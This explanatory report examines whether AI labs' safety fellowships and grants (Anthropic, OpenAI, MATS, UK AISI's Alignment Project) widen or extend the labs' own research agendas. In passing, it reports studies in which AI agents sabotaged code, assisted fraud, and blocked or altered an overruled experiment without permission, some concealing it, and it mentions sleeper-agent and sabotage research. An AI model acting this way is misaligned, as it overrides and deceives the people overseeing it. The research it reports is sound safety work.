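# Lab-funded fellowships and grants for AI safety research, and whether they widen or extend the labs' own agendas

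## What lab-funded safety programmes are, and what would count as diversification

In a lab-funded safety programme, an AI company pays for, or lends staff to, AI safety research by people it does not employ. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud in simulated workplaces. Aengus Lynch did the work as a fellow whom Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid but did not employ. One co-author, Samuel Bowman, is an Anthropic researcher and one of the potential mentors Anthropic lists for its fellowship.

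AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. In this field, a lab is a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their time), such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In-house research is research that a lab's own employees lead. A lab's safety portfolio is the set of safety topics it publishes on and the share of its output devoted to each. Money for outside researchers may support work beyond that portfolio or add researchers to topics already in it, depending partly on how the money reaches them.

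### Four arrangements

In a lab-funded fellowship, a lab pays for someone outside its staff to do full-time research for a fixed term. When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024, it told applicants that they would not officially be its employees. In a 2025 advertisement, Anthropic named the employer as a "third-party talent partner". OpenAI (2026) has announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

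A direct grant goes from the lab to a researcher who stays at a university or institute. The lab writes the call, reads the proposals and picks the winners, but the applicant normally proposes the project, and lab staff don't have to work on it.

A pooled fund takes money from several backers, including labs, and leaves the selection of projects to another body. The main example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research organisation) launched in July 2025. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund now stands at £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process. Anthropic,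 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do governments and philanthropies.

In a training programme, an independent organisation matches new safety researchers with mentors, some of whom work at labs. One such organisation is the nonprofit MATS, whose call for applicants, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS pays the stipends itself, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The labs contribute their mentors' working time, so "lab-funded" describes this arrangement only loosely.

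In practice the arrangements overlap. MATS lists a 2025 paper on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the people who deployed them, among its fellows' work, and Anthropic lists the same research among its own fellowship's projects. The paper is lab-affiliated, as is any paper that has a lab employee among its authors or mentors or received lab funding, regardless of who led the work. The label alone doesn't show who chose a paper's research question.

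### Where a funder can shape the work

Labs list research topics before their fellows begin work. Anthropic asks its fellows for work that fits its own research priorities, in areas such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may surpass their supervisors) and mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by its internal workings). OpenAI's priority areas for fellows include robustness, ethics, privacy-preserving methods and the oversight of agents, but the list is not exhaustive.

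The choice of whom to fund can also steer research, even if nobody tells the researchers what to do. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company picks from a varied pool of honest scientists, funds those whose views and methods already suit it, and then lets them work freely. Anthropic has Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, manage applications and interviews for its fellowship. OpenAI also directs its applicants' questions to an address at Constellation.

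Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. At MATS, mentors lead "streams", each with a research agenda, and applicants apply to the streams that interest them, so a fellow has more or less accepted an agenda before the first meeting. Fellows still have some freedom within that agenda. *Applying to MATS* describes fellows scoping their projects with the mentor in the early weeks, and fellows in the stream that Anthropic's staff run can pitch their own projects.

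Mentors continue to shape the work through small decisions, such as which experiment to run next, which odd result to investigate and when to drop an idea. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Fellows need that mentor's endorsement to stay on for another 6 or 12 months.

Compute (processing time for training and running models) and access to models limit which questions a researcher can study. Anthropic offers its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute but expects them to rely mainly on open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI will give its fellows credits for its public interface but no access to internal systems. These terms make it hard to study an unreleased model, or how a released one changed during training, even if the lab welcomes the topic.

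Another decision is whether to publish. Anthropic wants each project to end in a public output such as a paper, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies generally need approval before they publish. If that holds for mentors, a fellow who writes with one depends on the same approval. The prospect of a job at the lab after the programme can also affect the earlier decisions, since a fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to pick the project the lab most wants done.

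The table shows who holds each decision. For direct grants it gives what follows from the definition, because individual calls set their own terms.

| Decision | Lab-funded fellowship | Direct grant | Pooled fund | Lab mentor in a training programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of topics | Lab | Lab, in its call | Body that runs the fund, with expert advisers | Programme sets broad tracks; mentor sets the agenda within one |
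| Selection of people | Lab, with a recruiting partner | Lab | Body that runs the fund, with outside reviewers | Mentor and applicant rank each other; programme matches them |
| Choice of project | Mentor proposes; fellow chooses and shapes | Applicant proposes; lab accepts or declines | Applicant proposes; fund accepts or declines | Mentor and fellow together |
| Mentoring | Lab employees | None required | Optional expert support | Lab employee, with the programme's research managers |
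| Compute and model access | Lab | Grantee, from the grant; lab may add access | Grantee; fund may add compute | Programme pays for compute |
| Publication | Fellow and lab co-authors | Grantee, within the grant's terms | Grantee, within the fund's terms | Fellow and mentor |
| Hiring afterwards | Lab may hire | No set route | No set route | Lab may hire; mentor's endorsement counts for an extension |

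A lab takes part in every decision in the fellowship column but in hardly any in the pooled fund column. Alignment Project grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, but coalition partners may consider funding higher-value projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This is the one opening for a lab in the coalition to assess a project itself.

### Extension and diversification

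Extension is outside work on topics that the lab is pursuing in-house at the same time. Diversification is outside work on topics, or with methods or assumptions, that are absent or rare in the lab's in-house research at that time. Both terms are neutral, because if a lab has picked the right problems, funding more people to work on them may well be the best use of its money.

Diversity in research can mean new topics, new methods or assumptions, or new people, and a programme may bring one without the others. The clearest case is a new topic. For example, the Alignment Project is paying Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Whether this diversifies a particular lab's research depends on how much of that economics the lab already does, which can't be determined from a grant announcement.

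New methods or assumptions can arrive under an old heading. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wrote about misalignment, a standard Anthropic topic, and the two lead fellows did so within Anthropic's programme. But they tested an assumption behind much of the worry about it, namely that a dangerous AI would pursue its wrong goal consistently. In most of their experiments they had a model attempt the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

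error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. If its wrong answers scatter, variance makes up most of the error. The authors call variance's share of the total error, which runs from 0 to 1, error-incoherence. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, models grew more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The authors expect that when capable AI fails at complex work, the failure will often look like an industrial accident. However, their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

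The paper counts as both extension and diversification. The fellows extended an insider's agenda in topic and origin, since the "hot mess" theory comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who published it in 2023 and is now an Anthropic researcher, a listed mentor and the paper's last author. But they also questioned an assumption that other posts on Anthropic's alignment blog that winter started from, including one that tested whether auditors could catch models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company.

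The number of new people a programme brings in is the easiest sign of diversification to measure, but also the weakest. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, some of them from physics, mathematics or cybersecurity, and it doesn't require a doctorate or previous work in machine learning. A physicist who spends four months on a problem from the lab's list adds to the workforce and may later lead the field in a new direction, but has not yet widened the range of questions being studied. Anthropic presented both aims together in its 2024 announcement, saying in one sentence that it hoped to speed up progress towards its own safety priorities and in the next that it wanted "a diversity of perspectives".

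Any such verdict also needs a date, because a lab may ignore a topic one year and publish heavily on it the next, sometimes because outsiders showed that it mattered. The agentic misalignment paper that both MATS and Anthropic count as fellows' work appeared in 2025. In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used the same failure to study how well Anthropic's safety training generalises, and in July Lynch and colleagues published their follow-up. The July report looks like new ground when compared with Anthropic's alignment posts from the first half of 2024, which dealt with hidden triggers, jailbreaks and reward tampering, but it is an extension when compared with the May paper. The 2025 study can be misjudged in the opposite direction, since anyone who compares it with what Anthropic publishes now will see more of the same, although the in-house follow-up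 came later.

A comparison that treats Anthropic's alignment blog as a record of in-house research would partly compare the fellows with themselves. The blog carried three posts in May 2026, and Anthropic counts two of them, SLEIGHT-Bench and model spec midtraining, as its fellows' output. The comparison also depends on how broad its categories are, as do counts of overlap between papers. Almost everything counts as an extension if the category is "misalignment", and almost everything counts as new if it is "blackmail by an email agent".

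The same cohort can both extend and diversify a lab's agenda, because mentors differ in what they want to study. A lab can also split the two between programmes, as OpenAI may be doing by mentoring its own fellows and paying into a fund that others direct. It therefore makes sense to estimate what proportion of a programme's work does each.

### Control over topics and control over results

A funder can have the power to decide which research question someone works on (topic control) without using the power to change, delay or suppress their findings (control over results).

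The July report by Lynch and colleagues is a fair illustration, on a topic squarely within Anthropic's own agenda. In one scenario, the researchers cast each model as a research agent at a fictional AI project whose leader had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times per model. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, and Anthropic published these results on its own blog. The worst result came from a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11, whereas the Claude models told the team what they had done. (The researchers caution against ranking models by these rates, because they refined the scenario by testing it on some of the models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.) So a fellow can publish unflattering findings about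 the company that pays, but this case is much weaker evidence that a fellow could publish a finding that would seriously damage the company.

Topic control may also be the more important of the two. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that Coca-Cola funded extensive research into the link between sedentary living and obesity. The link is real and worth studying, and nobody had to falsify anything, but the research still drew attention away from sugar. Lab funding could similarly produce a large, sound literature on the failures that labs find interesting while some other failure goes unstudied. This is only a hypothesis for now, because the evidence Bak-Coleman and colleagues present comes from industries such as soft drinks, tobacco and social media, and none of it covers safety fellowships.

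### The case for the labs' agendas and the case against

Defenders of lab-led programmes point first to the labs' access. Labs train the models, so they often see a problem first. Kutasov and colleagues recall that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and that agentic misalignment was among the issues that surfaced. OpenAI argues that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of compute, which independent researchers often cannot get. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with researchers and funders, also stresses industry's research talent and its data from large-scale deployment. The help may be decisive for a newcomer, since a mentor who knows which problems are current can save months of false starts. Anthropic says that its researchers completed about a dozen projects with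 outside collaborators in the year before it opened the fellowship, and that many of these appeared at top venues. If these claims are right, a programme for outside researchers ought to extend the labs' own agendas.

Sceptics answer that a field which gets its problems, mentors and jobs from a few companies will share those companies' blind spots. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI*, a policy manager at a non-profit, called it "very problematic" to assume that the labs have the best scientists and therefore know what they are talking about, and funds student fellowships at universities instead. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance already affects what safety researchers investigate. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, a 2025 study of citations across AI research, found that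 papers funded by the largest technology companies were more insular, and its introduction warns that the industry's incentives can influence which questions seem worth pursuing. Neither work isolates the effect of a fellowship or a mentor, so they support the general worry more than a criticism of any particular programme.

OpenAI has endorsed much of both positions. In announcing its grant to the Alignment Project, it said that work depending on frontier models belongs with the labs, but it also asked for outside research that is "uncorrelated" and would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. When every team relies on the same assumption, adding teams gives no protection if that assumption is false. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how likely the labs are to be wrong about which problems matter, and on whether someone who spends four months with a lab's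 mentor, on a project the mentor proposed, could notice the mistake.

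## How the Anthropic Fellows Program chooses its topics, and where its fellows go

Anthropic has published a fairly full record of its fellowship in announcements and job advertisements, including a good deal about who proposes the research, what the fellows cost and how many of them the company hires. Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account, though, and much of it is recruitment material.

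### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

In December 2024 Anthropic announced a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work with its researchers for six months from March 2025. It offered fellows $2,100 a week and aimed for each to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper. The programme was mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety.

A second round began in October 2025. It had about 32 places, according to a Blockchain.News report on Anthropic's announcement. For that round, Anthropic cut the basic term to about two months and offered some fellows four more months, "based on how well the collaboration is going". By January 2026, Anthropic was advertising four-month terms at $3,850 a week for cohorts starting in May and July. It has since added a cohort for late September and opened applications for January 2027.

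Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows. If the first two rounds kept to their announced size, they included fewer than 50 of them, so at least three quarters of all fellows have started since. Anthropic's reports about its fellows as a whole therefore mostly describe people who finished recently or are still in the program.

### Who proposes the projects

Project selection begins inside Anthropic, where colleagues vet mentors' ideas before fellows hear them. When the programme had two-month terms, Anthropic advertised for someone to lead it, and the duties included collecting project proposals from its researchers, getting feedback on them and coordinating the selection of the best.

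The company also selects the fellows, and the tests it uses give some idea of what it wants from them. In 2025 Anthropic set applicants a 90-minute coding screen, a 55-minute coding interview, a five-hour take-home project and a 15-minute conversation with a team lead about research ideas. The current page says much the same in words: ability to execute on research matters much more than credentials. Most of the process thus tests whether applicants can carry out a project, and only a small part tests whether they would have thought of a different one. (The take-home project is research-focused, so it may test some of that too.)

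Fellows then meet the mentors. The 2025 cohort was to spend its first week in several project discussions, with follow-up conversations. Programme staff match fellows to projects by skills and interests, and the fellow and mentor then shape the project together. Fellows probably have the most freedom at this stage, because a pitch of a few paragraphs leaves open which models to test, what to measure and how to respond to odd early results.

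Anthropic asks for work that fits its research priorities, but how much this rules out depends on what the mentors pitch. They may give fellows the next step in their team's main line of work, or a speculative idea that no employee has time to try. Speculative projects would add variety to the research even though every idea came from inside Anthropic. The "hot mess" paper, which questioned a common assumption about how dangerous AI would fail, looks more like a speculative project. The proposals that weren't chosen would help show which kind is more common, but Anthropic's announcements mention only projects that went ahead.

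These documents also don't say how many pitches each fellow hears, how many fellows get their first choice, or how often fellows propose their own ideas. Anthropic describes the choice as free, but none of the announcements or advertisements includes a fellow's account of it. Testimony from fellows would help, though those who hope for a job at the company might hold back criticism. Some mentors come from outside Anthropic, which reduces its control over the proposals. For example, Anthropic lists Owain Evans, who does not work there, among the mentors of the subliminal learning project.

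In 2025, fellows started in October, and Anthropic planned a further checkpoint in mid-December to decide who would stay on for the extra four months. A review after two months favours projects that produce something quickly over unfamiliar topics, which usually take longer to get going. The four-month term has eased this pressure, although fellows can still hope for an extension.

In an advertisement for a programme lead, Anthropic wrote that its fellowship and similar programmes had in recent months led to a majority of its research papers and of new hires to its Alignment Science team. "Led to" is vague, and "similar programmes" presumably includes MATS. If the claim is even roughly right, though, the fellows' projects are a large part of the team's agenda and can hardly count as an addition to it. A team that relies on fellows for most of its papers has little reason to give them marginal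 questions. But people who shape that many of the papers must also have some influence on the direction of the team's research.

### What changed in the list of topics

In 2024 Anthropic named five research areas:

- scalable oversight
- adversarial robustness and AI control, meaning methods that keep AI systems safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular failure so that they can study it
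- interpretability
- AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems might have interests of moral importance and what to do if they have

The 2026 list has the same five areas, with slightly different names, plus AI security. Anthropic describes this as an expansion to "a wider range of safety research areas", though judging by the headings, it added only one. AI welfare, probably the least conventional area, was there from the start.

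Even security is less new than it looks. About a year before the most recent security project on the current page, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it puts on models that it considers more dangerous. This is a very clear case of a fellow extending the lab's own agenda, since the method went straight into protecting its product. It may also be one of the most useful things any fellow has done. The more recent project built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). When Anthropic advertised the security fellowship, it said Claude was already helping it find flaws in its own code, so the lab was working on the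 subject before it recruited those fellows.

The 2024 announcement also cited 18 pieces of earlier work across the five areas as examples for applicants. Anthropic marked 10 of them with an asterisk as collaborations between its mentors and outside researchers. Most of the other eight are Anthropic's own, including *Sleeper Agents*, on deceptive models that stay deceptive through safety training, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, on breaking down a language model's internal workings. Anthropic's people had therefore worked on almost all the examples applicants saw. A lab naturally knows its own papers best, and Anthropic offered these as representative examples and not as limits, but it did not point applicants to problems it had neglected.

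Since the ideas come from mentors, the list of mentors may be a better guide to change than the list of areas. The 2024 announcement listed 14 potential mentors, and the January 2026 advertisement for safety fellows listed 15 and noted that there are others. Nine people are on both lists. The six newcomers include Nicholas Carlini, who also mentors security fellows, and Samuel Bowman. So the research within each area may have changed more than the list of areas did, although most of the named mentors stayed the same for a year.

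### Fellowships outside safety

During 2026 Anthropic turned the fellowship into five tracks, which it lists as AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and societal impacts. In a September notice to its students, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, uses the economics track's newer name, the Anthropic Institute Fellows.

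Some of this work isn't safety research. Fellows in reinforcement learning may build training environments for safety-related tasks, or ones that make Claude more capable in the fellow's own field of expertise. Anthropic calls the latter projects "capabilities-focused" and supports those fellows directly, whereas Constellation helps to support fellows in safety and security. So far, all applicants have used one portal. Anthropic asks which tracks they prefer but considers them for every track by default, so someone who applies out of worry about catastrophic risk may also be considered for a project that makes Claude more capable. Anthropic says it is working to separate the applications.

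The economics and policy track is the most likely to bring in people who ask different questions. Anthropic (2026) advertised it on 1 May at $15,400 a month, which is four weeks at the other fellows' rate. Whether an economist's work there would diversify Anthropic's safety portfolio depends on whether studying AI's effects on jobs and institutions counts as safety research. A narrow definition would exclude much of that work.

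Anthropic changed the programme's stated purpose along with its tracks. In a posting from early 2026, it still described the programme as "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In the later posting for reinforcement learning, the purpose is to "foster AI research and engineering talent", and Anthropic keeps this wording in an advertisement for the January 2027 cohort. Anthropic also used to look for applicants motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It now uses a broader description across all five tracks, looking for people motivated by making AI safe and beneficial for society as a whole.

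The new wording is good evidence that the programme as a whole is no longer only a safety programme. One introduction now serves every track, so it has to suit an engineer who speeds up training runs as well as someone who studies deception. The wording doesn't show that Anthropic has cut back on safety fellows, because that depends on the number of places in each track, which the postings don't include. On the safety fellowship's page, Anthropic still promises work on some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". It also reports "more than 200 fellows" on its safety page but does not specify whether that total includes people on the other tracks.

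### What a fellow costs

A fellow on the 2026 terms gets $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 over four months according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Compute at about $15,000 a month adds another $60,000, for a total of roughly $125,000 per fellow, or about $25 million for 200 fellows.

These totals are estimates, not a published budget, and they assume the 2026 terms for every cohort, though the real terms varied. A member of the first cohort would have cost about $115,000 for six months, at $2,100 a week plus a research budget of about $10,000 a month. In 2025, a fellow who left after two months would have cost around $48,000, and one who stayed for all six around $145,000, if both had the $15,000 a month for compute and research that Anthropic quoted at the time. These differences have little effect on the total if most fellows came later. The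 estimate also assumes that fellows spent their whole compute allowance, and it leaves out benefits, workspaces and mentors' time. Mentors' time could be a large expense, since the advertised salary for the programme's lead alone was $210,000 to $435,000 a year.

The fellowship has cost Anthropic roughly $25 million over less than two years, probably somewhat less than the £27 million that the Alignment Project's backers have contributed in total.

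The terms also weaken the argument that lab-led programmes offer special access. In 2024 Anthropic limited fellows to open-source models and public interfaces, and the 2026 postings only allow for exceptions. Most fellows are evidently still doing research that anyone with $15,000 a month for compute could do. Anthropic gives them the money, colleagues who know the field and a mentor's judgement about which questions are worth asking. If that judgement is good, it may help them more than access to an unreleased model would, but it is also the most likely way for them to pick up the lab's blind spots.

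### How many publish, and how many Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published several sets of results for its fellows, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Where the figures appear | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Programme page for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
| Advertisement, January 2026 | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
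| Reinforcement learning advertisement, later in 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25–50% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Current programme page | Over 65% of all fellows published work | Over 35% from past cohorts joined full-time to work on safety |

The 80% and 40% figures date back at least to an Anthropic post of 11 December 2025, which Blockchain.News reported in *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*. The second round was then two months old, so when Anthropic wrote of its "previous cohorts" in January, it probably meant little more than the first. It later changed the phrase to "one of our earlier cohorts". If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 40% would be four to six people, and one fellow's decision would move the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

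Producing a paper is also different from publishing work, since a fellow can write a paper that never comes out, and Anthropic counts research tools such as Petri as published work. Taken at face value, the rate has fallen. If 12 of 15 fellows in the first cohort (80%) produced papers and 130 of 200 have published overall, then 118 of the other 185 (64%) have published. But the first cohort had six months and most later fellows had four, and many recent projects may still be on their way to publication. Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the drop is due to these factors and how much is a real decline.

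A decline would not necessarily be a bad sign for diversification either. Projects on unfamiliar questions fail more often, so a programme that took more chances should expect fewer papers. An 80% success rate is impressive for newcomers to a field, but it would also be expected if mentors pitched problems they already knew how to solve.

Figures on jobs are hard to compare because some count offers and others count hires. Fellows can turn offers down, so the share who get one should normally be higher than the share who join, yet Anthropic has given "over 40%" for both. Perhaps nearly everyone accepted, or perhaps the company used one number for two things. The range of 25–50% in the later advertisement counts offers across several cohorts, while the current 35% counts fellows who joined. The difference between 40% and 35% is not evidence that Anthropic has become choosier, because the first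 figure covers offers to a few early fellows and the second covers hires from a larger, later group, some of whom may not yet have had time to join.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found such discrepancies to be common. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field, audited 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety, including Anthropic's. Several gave different figures in different places for job offers or placements. She did not name them, and she attributed the discrepancies to organisations updating their numbers at different times.

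### The fellowship as recruitment

Anthropic openly recruits through the fellowship. In the 2024 announcement, the company said it wanted people who were excited about doing empirical safety research full-time, including after the programme. By August 2025 it wanted people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and it added that outside collaborations had given its teams substantial evidence about whom to hire. The programme's lead works with the company's recruiters to place successful fellows at Anthropic and other safety organisations.

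The critical reading is that fellows who hope for a job have an incentive to do work the company values. This may have little effect on their choice of topic, because the pitches already limit them to projects Anthropic's researchers want done. It could matter more later, if a fellow's results raise a question that nobody at the lab is working on. With perhaps two months left, the fellow has to choose between pursuing that question and finishing the paper the mentor had in mind, and the prospect of a job favours finishing the paper. This is plausible, but the documents contain no direct evidence that it happens.

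Recruitment could also narrow the field, though more slowly. If the lab hires the people whose interests best match its own, they will later pitch projects to new fellows. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, cites Sara Price as an alumna who went to Anthropic, and Anthropic now lists her as a potential mentor. This is only one case, and people who arrive from outside can bring new interests. A hire may even diversify a lab's research more than a four-month project does, since employees stay longer and can work with models that fellows rarely use.

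On the favourable reading, the fellowship supplies safety researchers to organisations that need them. Anthropic says that the 35% of fellows who joined it work full-time on safety. If AI companies are going to build powerful systems whatever anyone else does, it is good for them to employ more safety researchers, even if all of them work on the company's agenda. Anthropic adds that it has "supported many more fellows" to do safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. The phrase might mean that more fellows went to other organisations than to Anthropic, or just that quite a few did.

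Where those other fellows go matters a good deal for diversification. People who take Anthropic's training to a government institute or start a research group might open new lines of work, or they might carry Anthropic's agenda into places that used to have a different one. There is little independent data on where they go. Clay traced more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, but Anthropic's was not among them.

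Even a complete list of destinations would not show how many researchers the fellowship has added to the field. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement adds a researcher only if that person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. She also cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, in a field short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If Żurek is right, the scarcest thing Anthropic contributes is its mentors' time rather than new junior researchers, and the mentors spend that time largely on questions they proposed themselves.

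If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, the cost works out at about $360,000 for each of the 70 recruits, on the same assumptions as the earlier cost estimate. That is within the annual salary range for the programme's lead, and it seems a lot to spend on recruitment alone. Anthropic presumably values the research too, and a company paying for both has reason to want fellows whose work its own teams can use.

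Thomas-Walters suggests a fairly cheap study, which would compare how many applicants just above and just below a programme's cut-off score work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups are probably little different when they apply. Most programmes are too small to do this on their own, but Anthropic's, with more than 200 fellows, may have a better chance. The study could also compare the topics applicants go on to work on. If narrowly rejected applicants studied a wider range of problems than narrowly accepted ones, that would be decent evidence that the fellowship pulls people towards the lab's agenda. If the two groups studied much the same things, it would be more likely that the applicants already shared that agenda when they applied.

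## Grant terms: OpenAI's own calls and the pooled funds that labs pay into

OpenAI has paid outsiders for safety research on three different sets of terms. It called for grant proposals in December 2023, gave money to a British government fund in February 2026, and opened a fellowship much like Anthropic's that September. Because the same company paid each time, comparing the three makes it easier to see how the terms affect the choice of topics, although OpenAI's own safety teams also changed a great deal in that time.

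| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Safety Fellowship | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | December 2023 | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Total money | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | Not announced | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Size of one award | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student | $3,850 a week, plus up to $15,000 a month for compute | £50,000 to £1 million |
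| Who lists the topics | OpenAI | OpenAI | UK AISI, with advisers |
| Who selects | OpenAI | OpenAI | UK AISI, with outside reviewers |
| Lab mentors | None mentioned | Yes | None required |

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

The Fast Grants were part of OpenAI's Superalignment project, which sought ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that such systems could arrive within ten years and that its existing training methods might not be enough to align them. At the time, it aligned its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. This method only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code for hidden dangers.

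OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It offered $10 million in total, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could apply, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants didn't need previous experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline.

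At the top of its list of preferred directions, OpenAI put weak-to-strong generalization, which asks what a capable model learns from a supervisor less capable than itself. Since there are no superhuman systems to test, researchers use two ordinary models as stand-ins. A small model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. The larger model could simply learn to repeat the mistakes. It could also do better than its teacher, if it already has most of the knowledge it needs and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. A common score is the share of the gap in performance that the larger model closes:

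gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large one would get 90% with correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score near 1 would suggest that people's flawed supervision could still bring out most of what a superhuman model can do.

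OpenAI next listed interpretability, including the idea of an AI lie detector, and scalable oversight. It also welcomed many other directions, such as honesty, robustness and whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer.

The Fast Grants' topics were clearly meant to extend OpenAI's own research. The Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, are both listed as contributors to the call, and the team published its first paper on weak-to-strong generalization in the same month. But the list of topics was open-ended, and OpenAI was keen to bring in people who had never worked on alignment. The call also didn't mention mentors, so grantees probably had more freedom than a fellow who meets a mentor every week.

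It's hard to tell how they used that freedom. OpenAI published the call before it made any awards, and there seems to be no public list of recipients. Someone could reconstruct part of the list from papers' acknowledgements, where grantees usually name their funders. That would miss grants that never led to a paper, which may well include a disproportionate share of the projects furthest from established research.

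The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of its compute over four years, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team about five months after the call, before any student could have completed a one-year fellowship. It doesn't appear to have published an account of what happened to the grants afterwards.

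The dissolution also makes the grants harder to judge. If OpenAI cut back its in-house work on weak-to-strong generalization, a grantee who continued the same project went from extending the lab's research to diversifying it. But the research may have continued without the team. In 2026 OpenAI still described methods that keep alignment in step with growing capabilities as a large part of its internal effort.

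### The Safety Fellowship

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays fellows $3,850 a week and provides up to $15,000 a month for compute, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). Anthropic advertised the same weekly pay and about the same compute budget for its 2026 fellows. OpenAI's programme runs for about 21 weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so each fellow costs it roughly $80,000 in stipend and up to $71,000 in compute. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes as a nonprofit. Anthropic also uses Constellation, so the two labs bring people into the field partly through the same organisation.

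The seven priority areas OpenAI named for its fellowship include safety evaluation, scalable mitigations, misuse that could cause severe harm, and privacy. Privacy has no counterpart among the research areas Anthropic lists for its safety fellows. Interpretability was second on OpenAI's list in 2023 but isn't a named priority for the fellowship. This may be because fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which makes it difficult to study the inner workings of its models, though they could still study open models.

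OpenAI invites applications from social scientists and specialists in privacy or human-computer interaction, as well as computer scientists. But Exame reports that the company prefers people who program in Python, and that candidates who get past the application form face technical tests and interviews with mentors. A sociologist who can't code may struggle to get through this process, even with a question that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. Because mentors help select the fellows, they also have some say over which research questions enter the program before any project is discussed.

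It's too early to judge the research. The programme is three weeks old as of early October 2026, and fellows have until February to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or other substantial output. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the fellows or their projects yet.

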